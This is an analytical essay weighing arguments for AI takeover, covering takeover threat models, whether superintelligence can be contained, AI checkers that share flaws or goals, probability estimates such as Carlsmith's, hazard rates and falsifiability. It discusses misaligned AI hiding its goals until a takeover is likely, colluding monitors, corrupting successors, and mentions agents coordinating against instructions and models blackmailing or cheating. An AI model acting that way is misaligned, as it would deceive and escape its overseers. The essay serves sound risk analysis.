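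Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI no more intelligent than people could defeat us if there were enough of it. He imagines a system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. As soon as training ended, the developers could use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

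That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow into the billions as the copies earn money to pay for more computers. The copies would have no bodies, but he thinks we should still worry about them, as we should about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

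More recent figures are similar. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) per day and that a day's work by a researcher takes about 500,000 tokens. That is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

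A large population isn't enough to win, however. The United States has over 300 million people and couldn't defeat the rest of the world combined. AI systems would also depend on electricity and hardware that people control, at least at first. Karnofsky admits that our ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for them, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way to protect itself. That may be right, but his scenarios are speculative, and a prediction of takeover depends most on this step.

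Karnofsky also explicitly assumes that AI systems would coordinate against us, since he only wants to show what would happen if they did. But the numbers argument depends on most AI systems having seriously conflicting goals, and P2 is only the claim that *some* will. The argument is much stronger if all the copies come from one model and share its goals. They might then cooperate more easily than 300 million humans would.

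### Before and after

People usually make technology safe by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence. They describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, "on the first try".

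A first try can succeed, as it did when Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon. Apollo 10 had rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface, and the engineers had a trusted theory of gravity for the rest of the descent. Nobody has a comparable theory of what happens to an AI's goals as it becomes more powerful. An AI might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make a rehearsal less reliable.

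Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp gap between AI that people can easily switch off and AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI to pass through many such intermediate stages, when people can find and fix problems. Similarly, they argue that if scientists made each generation of humans more intelligent than the last, the enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many opportunities to notice problems first.

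Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developing AI gradually wouldn't make it safe. They compare it to raising unfriendly dragons, which could act together to roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. A comment on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the argument without the analogy. People can learn from their failures before AI is able to kill them, but after that "failure kills the observer". However gradual the change, something people learned before that point still has to work after it.

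I think both sides are partly right, because gradual progress can make the untested step much smaller but doesn't remove it. An employee who has been trusted with £10,000 and then £100,000, and stolen neither, might still steal £1 million. But their employer has more reason for confidence than one who starts by trusting someone with £1 million. How much more confidence is justified depends on whether a thief would have stolen the smaller sums.

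The Microsoft example also depends on features of the company that AI may lack. In 2000, an American judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order the following year, and the company later accepted milder restrictions. Outsiders could restrain Microsoft partly because it depended on courts, customers and thousands of employees. Any of them might have refused to cooperate or talked to the press, whereas an AI system made up of identical copies might contain no whistleblowers.

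### Speed, concealment and warning signs

Barnett and colleagues have to assume that the intermediate period will last long enough to be useful. Suppose it takes six months to find, understand and fix a problem. A three-year period then allows six rounds. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the period shrinks to less than four months, which is too short for even one. AI might also speed up the repairs, as Chan and colleagues note, but not necessarily by as much. One reader of *The Problem*, an essay that sets out MIRI's case, thinks a three-year period with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely.

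Yudkowsky and Soares can allow for slow progress, but only if they assume that misaligned AI will stay hidden. An AI might have good reason to wait. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking control now and would have a 90% chance in a few years. If it cares only about eventually succeeding, it does better to wait, provided it has more than about a 6% chance of surviving until then with its goals intact. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might therefore act early and give us a warning, unless it expected its successors to share its goals.

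But waiting takes skill, because an AI has to understand its situation and avoid revealing its goals by mistake. If there were 20 misaligned systems during the intermediate period and each had an independent 10% chance of revealing its goals, the chance of at least one warning would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because a system that hid its goals well would probably have successors that did too. So a lot depends on whether AI learns to conceal its goals before people learn to detect them, and neither side can deduce which will happen first.

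People would also have to respond correctly to any warning. They might remove the behaviour they had noticed without changing the goal behind it, then believe the problem was solved. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Ord is more hopeful in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks that if progress is gradual, the danger will become visible and leaders will want an agreement out of self-preservation. But he warns that self-improving AI could make five years of progress in one, and so skip the smaller failures that would have alarmed people.

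### Is control mathematically impossible?

If controlling a superintelligence were provably impossible, the rest of this discussion would be moot. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) offers a proof that it is impossible. The proof builds on Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

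The halting problem asks for a checker that can correctly predict whether any program will stop on a given input. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist and the problem is unsolvable.

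Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. They imagine adding an instruction that harms people to the end of any harmless program. The new program causes harm only if the original program stops, because otherwise it never reaches that instruction. A perfect harm checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because it would be able to run any program.

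The proof is correct, but we can learn little about superintelligence from it, because it doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent and applies equally to an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who follows strict rules is in effect a universal computer. So employers manage to control clerks even though no program can predict correctly, for every possible set of written instructions, whether a clerk who follows them will do harm.

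The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program, but people need one that works for the system they build. It is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" once will stop, even though no method works for all programs. Engineers can also design programs to be easy to check, for instance by limiting in advance how many times each step can repeat. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify some programs this way, such as those that schedule trains.

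A checker could also block any action it can't prove is safe, just as airport staff can turn away any bag they aren't sure about. It would sometimes block harmless actions, so it wouldn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires allowing everything that does no harm. But it would not let a harmful action through.

One of their examples shows how much people can achieve in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify all of them. When they wrote the paper, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the best possible. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, by working out what all the other five-state programs do.

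Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because we would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and for that it would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world. This is a serious practical objection. "Harm" is also much harder to define than "stop", and today's AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody designed to be easy to check. The halting problem doesn't prove that these difficulties are insurmountable, though they may be.

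### Impossible orders and too many options

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects many more arguments of this kind in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), and concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In one, a person orders an AI to disobey. The AI can't obey that order without disobeying it, so no AI can follow every possible order.

The same is true of soldiers, and armies don't lose control of them as a result. To prevent a takeover, people only need an AI to accept the few orders that matter most, such as an order to stop. Yampolskiy also describes a more realistic difficulty. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, an AI that obeys literally might stop in the middle of the motorway. One that uses its own judgement would be safer, but the more it decides, the less control the passenger has. This is a reason to expect people to lose some control as AI becomes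 more useful, though not irreversibly.

Another argument relies on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes remain possible. A superintelligence could presumably do many more things than people could respond to, so it seems people couldn't control it.

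But this formula assumes that if the regulator always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. That is often false. A locked door keeps out a burglar whichever book he wants to steal, and a working off switch would stop an AI whatever it was planning. People can also make *D* smaller by limiting what an AI can do. Ashby's law explains why people couldn't control a superintelligence by answering its moves one at a time, but it doesn't settle whether they could build an off switch that kept working, or would use it in time.

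### Could AI systems check one another?

If people are too slow or too ignorant to supervise a superintelligence, other AI systems might do it for them. Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. A weaker AI, or even a person, can supervise a stronger one on tasks like this. But it may be about as hard to tell whether a plan for the world economy is safe as to devise one.

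Using several checkers should help, but less so if they share flaws. If each of three checkers has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous action and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the chance of failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, and adding more checkers with the same flaw cannot bring it below 5%.

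Shared goals would be worse than shared blind spots, because the checkers might notice the danger and choose not to report it. For this reason, copies of the same model would be especially unreliable checkers. Models from different companies might be better, though similar training could give them similar goals. According to Chan and colleagues, how to use AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem. They describe an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated with one another even though OpenAI had told them to work separately.

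Even AI systems with different goals might cooperate against us. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between them would not help if they all preferred a deal with each other to human control. But they would have to find out what the others wanted, agree on how to divide the gains, and trust each other to keep the agreement. Any system that expected to do badly from the deal would have a reason to warn people. If some systems wanted people to stay in charge, the conspirators would also have to avoid approaching one of those by mistake.

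People might also build up trust gradually, by using each generation of AI to check the next, slightly more capable one. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten successors in a row will be trustworthy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. People could improve these odds if they could detect a failure and go back a generation. But Ord points out that a single misaligned AI that helped design its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them, and each would then check the next in pursuit of the same wrong goals.

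## How certain can the conclusion be, and what does "eventually" add?

Nobody can be sure of every premise in either takeover argument. But if an argument is valid, probability theory limits how uncertain its conclusion can be, given how uncertain its premises are.

### How doubt adds up

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out this limit. A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. Adams and Levine stated the theorem in 1975 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

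Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the proof with a matchbox of length 1 and two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Together the matches measure 1.7, so if both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Each match stands for a premise, and its length is that premise's probability. The overlap is the probability that both premises are true, which is therefore at least 0.7. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is also at least 0.7. Its uncertainty is then at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning works for more premises.

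In a long argument, small uncertainties in the premises can add up until the conclusion has no guaranteed support. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it is nearly certain that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these premises imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. Each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, and the million uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the conclusion's probability.

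The power-seeking argument has six premises once we add the two it leaves out. If each premise is 90% likely, their uncertainties add up to 60%, so the argument guarantees only that takeover is at least 40% likely. If each is 95% likely, that minimum rises to 70%.

These are worst cases, in which no two premises are false together. If someone instead doubted all six for the same reason, such as a suspicion that AI is about to stop improving, the premises would all be false in the same cases, and the probability that all six are true could be 90%.

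To get an exact figure, we have to ask how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true, and multiply the answers:

P(all true) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

If each of six steps is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 95% per step, it is about 74%. To reach 90% overall, the steps would have to average more than 98%.

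The conclusion can be more likely than this, because a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example in the way the succession argument describes. Suppose that both arguments need people to build superintelligence, which is 90% likely, and that each then has five further steps at 90%. The five steps in each argument have a 59% chance of all being true. If the two sets of steps were independent, the chance that at least one argument has all its premises true would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.41²), or about 75%. The actual chance would be lower, because both sets require AI to keep whatever power it gains.

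### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2021. He considered the period up to 2070 and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It will be possible and affordable to build AI with the abilities, planning and awareness of power that he describes: 65%.
- There will be strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
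- Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
- That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises yields about 5%. Without the last premise, which is about how bad the outcome would be, the result is 5.4%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

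He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His answer ranged from about 1% with low values for all the premises to about 40% with high values. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He suspected that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also knew that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

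Companies now build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader today might treat the first two premises as settled. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other estimates gives an overall probability of about 10%. But the other estimates are conditional on the first two premises, and they can change depending on how soon those come true. When Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, he allowed for the progress researchers might make on alignment in 50 years. If the systems arrive much sooner, researchers have less time to make that progress, and the third premise becomes more likely.

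Estimates this explicit are still unusual. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk typically convey uncertainty by discussing it or describing several scenarios, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities or limits on risk. Even shaky numbers show where two people disagree. Someone who thinks 5% is far too low has to say which premise should have a higher probability, or describe a route to disaster that the premises leave out.

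### Counting the ways to escape

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us.
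- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us.

They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, since a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They work this out for several imaginary forecasters, who give the stories these chances of success:

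| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine on each story, and so by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, on which the estimates differ only about threefold.

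"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is at least about 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau happened. An optimist might well be that sure, but the calculation shows that optimists depend on uncertain premises too.

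These figures are not estimates of a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI that has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Humanity would survive a takeover by Butler's kindly machines, for example.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's 6.25% is too low because the stories depend on one another. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that won't work if they can't align AI. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight has a 25% chance of working, and the risk rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on alignment and another third on a successful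 ban, the risk is about 10.4%.

This is a good warning, but it doesn't reveal an error in the formula. The moderate optimist's 50% for oversight was already supposed to be conditional on the other three stories having failed. Grossi gives a reason to think that people who say 50% haven't fully accounted for that condition.

His other objection, that the list of stories may be incomplete, lowers the figure. Nobody can say how likely the missing stories are. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance of success halves the risk to about 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to about 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range without assuming something about the stories we haven't thought of. He distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. He gives the example of Bell Laboratories, which at first refused to patent the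 laser because nobody there could see a use for it in telephones.

The stories can also interfere with one another. Grossi imagines an accident that frightens governments into ending funding for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have to control it with outdated methods. The attempted ban would have made oversight less likely to work, and simply multiplying four numbers would probably not account for this.

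The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using both approaches. An argument for disaster gives a lower bound on the probability of disaster, because it leaves out other routes to disaster. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it leaves out other ways to survive. For example, many misaligned superintelligences might keep one another in check, which isn't oversight in the usual sense. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

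In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but that would be surprising. However, people know why guests miss parties because they have been to many, and Grossi denies that we have comparable knowledge about AI.

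The bounds also hold only if their inputs are right. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% cover different outcomes over different periods, so they don't form a lower and upper bound on a single probability. Cappelen and colleagues also chose the 6.25% as an illustration.

### Does splitting an argument into steps bias the answer?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to warn that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

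One cause is that people don't revise their opinions enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the contest, his chance of passing any one stage is 50%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but his real chance of passing all six stages is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2, or about 27%. Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is about 81%.

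The same could happen with AI. If the first few premises of the power-seeking argument came true, we would probably have learned that AI is harder to control than we had hoped, and the remaining premises would look more likely.

Arbital gives other causes. People may overlook alternative routes to the same result. They also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, and anyone who never goes above 90% for a single step can't assign a six-step argument a probability above 53%, however good the evidence. A sceptic may also be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, recommends not using the method at all.

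One example he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one serious route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by estimating each step, and do much better than by guessing the total. He also thought that two failures, Silver's forecast and his own estimate, were too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

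A company can count how many customers complete each step and correct its figures, but nobody can do that for a takeover, so the business example is less encouraging than it looks.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes the same accusation against a more recent estimate. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five possible escapes from disaster and estimated their chances at 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones had failed. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or a 2.6% chance that all five fail. The blogger replied that he had made this assumption explicit at each stage, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting that an argument needs all its steps.

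Harms answers that people can say "given the earlier stages" without really imagining them. He shows that the method could produce pessimism just as easily. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. If 99% seems a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving each year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%.

Splitting lowers the probability of whatever outcome needs every step to succeed, so it has no built-in bias towards optimism. Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by rewriting his argument with three premises and by estimating the chance that all would be well. He got about the same answer each time, though he admitted he was used to thinking with the original six premises. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things an argument requires. The best protection is probably to split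 a question both ways and treat a large difference between the answers as a sign of a mistake.

### From a yearly risk to "eventually"

Harms's century of 99% guesses is also a calculation with a hazard rate. If the hazard in year *t* is *h*_t, the chance of getting through that year without a takeover is 1 − *h*_t. The chance of a takeover at some point in a period is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − *h*_t)

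where ∏ means multiplying together the figures for every year in the period. At a constant 1% a year, this gives 63% in a century and over 99% in five. At a constant 0.1%, it gives only about 10% in a century but over 99% in 5,000 years. Any constant hazard, however small, makes a takeover practically certain if nothing else ends the process.

A falling hazard can give a very different result. If it starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, to 0.95% in the second year and about 0.90% in the third, the chance of a takeover over all time is only about 18%, nearly all of it in the first century. If it falls by 1% a year instead, the chance over all time is about 63%.

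A takeover is certain in the long run only if the yearly hazards add up to infinity, or if one of them reaches 100%. Even then, it can take too long to matter. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These hazards add up to infinity, but so slowly that the chance of a takeover would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, while the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

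Whether "eventually" makes a takeover likely therefore depends on how fast the hazard falls. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk of destruction to persist over a few thousand years if people have to rely on oversight. Every safeguard has a weak point, such as a shutdown switch that may fail or a supervisor who may miss something, and small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Even if AI helps with safety, they expect new abilities to outpace safety measures sometimes. As long as AI seems safe, developers will be tempted to make it more powerful.

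These are good reasons to think the hazard won't quickly fall to zero. But the total risk could still stay well below 100% if the hazard fell fast enough, which might happen if AI stopped improving at some point or if each new ability posed less of a problem than the last. Cappelen and colleagues give no reason why the dangerous periods must keep coming at a steady rate for thousands of years.

The hazard also falls as we learn from each year that passes without a takeover. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI poses a 2% risk of takeover each year, and a 50% chance that it poses none. The hazard in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example. But each year without a takeover is evidence that AI is harmless. After a century the hazard is down to about 0.23%, and the chance that a takeover will have happened by then is 43% instead of 63%. However long we wait, the chance that a takeover will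 have happened never goes above 50%. Harms's 63% is too high for the same reason that Silver's 2% was too low, which is that both calculations leave out what we would learn from the earlier steps.

Extra time also makes S3 and P1 more likely, because researchers who fail this century may succeed in a later one. Cappelen and colleagues make this point about technical plateaus, noting that a shortage of training data may matter for decades but hardly for millennia. But extra time makes S1 more doubtful, because present politics may not last a thousand years.

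### Outcomes that would rule out a takeover

Something else could also permanently prevent a takeover. Humanity could die out from another cause, AI development could end for good, or people could build institutions that keep AI under control for as long as both exist.

Suppose the hazard of a takeover is a constant *a* per year, and the combined hazard of these rival outcomes is a constant *b*. The chance that neither happens in a given year is 1 − *a* − *b*, so the chance of a takeover at some point is

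*a* + *a*(1 − *a* − *b*) + *a*(1 − *a* − *b*)² + … = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

This ignores the small chance that both would happen in the same year. If *a* and *b* are both 1%, the chance of a takeover is 50%, even with unlimited time. If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.3%, it is 25%. Making both hazards ten times as large would make one of the outcomes happen sooner but wouldn't change which was more likely. With unlimited time, the chance of a takeover depends only on how large its hazard is compared with the competing hazards.

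Natural extinction is too slow to make much difference. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which corresponds to an extinction hazard of roughly one in a million per year. If the hazard of takeover were 1% per year, the chance that takeover came before natural extinction would be 99.99%. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could make extinction much more likely, which would lower the chance of takeover but wouldn't be a good reason for optimism.

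The other two rivals have to last, because a ban that governments abandon after a century only delays a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development and accidents held back nuclear power, but that no such lesson has shaped a technology for a thousand years. Even a ban with a 99.9% chance of surviving each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a millennium.

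But AI rule also has to last to count as a takeover. Someone who argues that no human institution lasts forever needs to explain why rule by AI would. It might last because an AI government could copy itself, wouldn't grow old and might be very good at spotting rebellions. But people with reliable AI could use some of the same advantages to make their own institutions last, so if technology makes permanent rule possible, the permanent rulers could be either humans or AI.

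This is also why a takeover doesn't follow from the idea that anything possible happens sooner or later. It is possible that AI will permanently take control, and also possible that people will permanently secure it. These can't both happen, so at least one of them never will.

Over an unlimited time horizon, a small yearly risk can become a near certainty, but only if the risk doesn't dwindle and nothing permanently rules out a takeover first. Waiting longer can't establish either condition, so someone who is unsure of them should also be unsure of the conclusion. For example, if there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold, and a 20% chance of a takeover if they don't, the probability of a takeover over all time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%.

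### A claim without a deadline

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. If people are still in charge in 2071, the claim that AI will have disempowered them by 2070 is false. No date could refute the claim that AI will *eventually* take over, because its defenders could always reply that it hasn't happened yet.

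Years without a takeover still count as evidence against the claim that one will eventually happen, but how strongly depends on the annual hazard the claim implies. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that AI poses a constant 1% annual hazard and that it poses none. After a century without a takeover, the probability of the 1% hazard falls from 50% to about 27%. If we instead compare a 0.1% hazard with none, its probability falls only to about 48%. Someone who never specifies a hazard can respond to the lack of a takeover by assuming a smaller one, which the same evidence counts against less.

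Removing the deadline makes the claim more likely to be true but less informative. A takeover in 20 years and one in 20,000 would both fulfil it, although they call for very different responses. The claim is still meaningful and could still be true. A takeover would easily confirm it, and critics can still attack its premises. Defenders who want credit for a risky prediction have to state a hazard rate or name something we should expect to observe long before a takeover.

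## Can evidence from today's AI count for or against the argument?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but millions of people use weaker AI every day. If the power-seeking argument is right about where AI is heading, their experience should provide some evidence for it. Barnett and colleagues think the argument's best-known defenders have made it impossible to test with such evidence.

### The charge

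A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with testable consequences for the AI systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and call a theory without such consequences "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and that the two then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these models all along.

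Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's motives, because developers train it to behave that way and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but we don't take the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

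Barnett had earlier made a similar complaint on his own. If a model of the world justifies high confidence in disaster, he argued, it should also yield novel predictions about what will happen before the disaster. Good theories usually make such predictions. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month.

Defenders sometimes answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. For instance, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. But physicists know this only because they have observed many such atoms decay.

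Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting how today's models misbehave. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that researchers had seen AI earn rewards in unintended ways before he wrote about the subject. In 1998, for example, a simulated cyclist rewarded for riding towards a goal rode in circles instead. A prediction that most experts would have made is no reason to prefer his theory to theirs.

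### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

One reply is that a theory can be tested only against a rival. Suppose two people watching a kitchen fire both expect it to spread, but one thinks it will destroy the house and the other thinks it will burn out at the kitchen door. Until the fire reaches the door, neither can prove the other wrong. If the second calls the first's theory unfalsifiable, the first can say the same about the second's.

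On this view, people who feared AI correctly predicted that it would become highly capable and act as an agent, while many others expected neither. But these correct predictions aren't evidence against someone who also expected capable agents and thinks people will keep control of them.

The reply is right that evidence always favours one theory over another by some amount, but it isn't quite right about strict falsifiability. A takeover would refute the claim that AI will never take over, but however long we wait without one, we can't refute the claim that it eventually will.

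If both theories predict the same behaviour from today's AI, defenders of the argument can't cite blackmail or cheating by today's AI as support, and critics can't cite polite chatbots as a refutation. The case for a takeover then has to rest on the general arguments for P1 to P4.

### How much an observation should change our minds

Call the theory *T*, its rival *R* and the observation *E*. If one of the two theories must be true, Bayes' theorem gives

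P(*T* given *E*)/P(*R* given *E*) = P(*T*)/P(*R*) × P(*E* given *T*)/P(*E* given *R*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The observation favours *T* if this ratio is above 1, *R* if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1.

Let *T* be the theory that current training methods give capable AI goals that conflict seriously with ours, and let *R* be the theory that they don't. Suppose someone thinks *T* is 20% likely, and a new model then behaves well in a long series of tests. If the probability of this good behavior is 0.90 under *T* and 0.98 under *R*, the likelihood ratio is about 0.92. This lowers the odds on *T* from 0.25 to about 0.23, and its probability from 20% to about 19%.

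Good behaviour is therefore only very weak evidence against *T*. If ten models behaved well and their results were independent, the probability would fall to about 10%. But results from models trained in similar ways are not independent, and many polite conversations with one model are not independent tests of its goals.

Good behaviour can be so probable under *T* because an AI with bad goals might hide them. The more concealment a defender expects, the less they can learn from any test. In the table, the probability of good behaviour under *R* stays at 98%, and the starting belief in *T* is 20%.

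| Chance of good behaviour if *T* is true | Belief in *T* after good behaviour | Belief in *T* after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 88% |
| 90% | 19% | 56% |
| 98% | 20% | 20% |

If someone expects little concealment, good behaviour would more than halve their belief. If they expect enough concealment to reach 98%, good behaviour would not lower their belief, but misbehaviour would not raise it either, because it is just as likely under *R*.

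In every row, the two results average exactly 20% when weighted by how likely each is. The possible outcomes of an observation therefore can't all support the same theory. It is a mistake for a pessimist to treat blackmail as proof of bad goals and politeness as proof of cunning, or for an optimist to conclude from good behaviour that AI is easy to align and from bad behaviour that developers catch problems in time.

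Likewise, anyone who has grown more confident of disaster because of what AI has done should be able to say what AI could have done to make them less confident. People can also change their minds through reasoning alone, as a mathematician does on finding a proof, but then they should present the reasoning as their evidence rather than the AI's behaviour.

### What the cookies show

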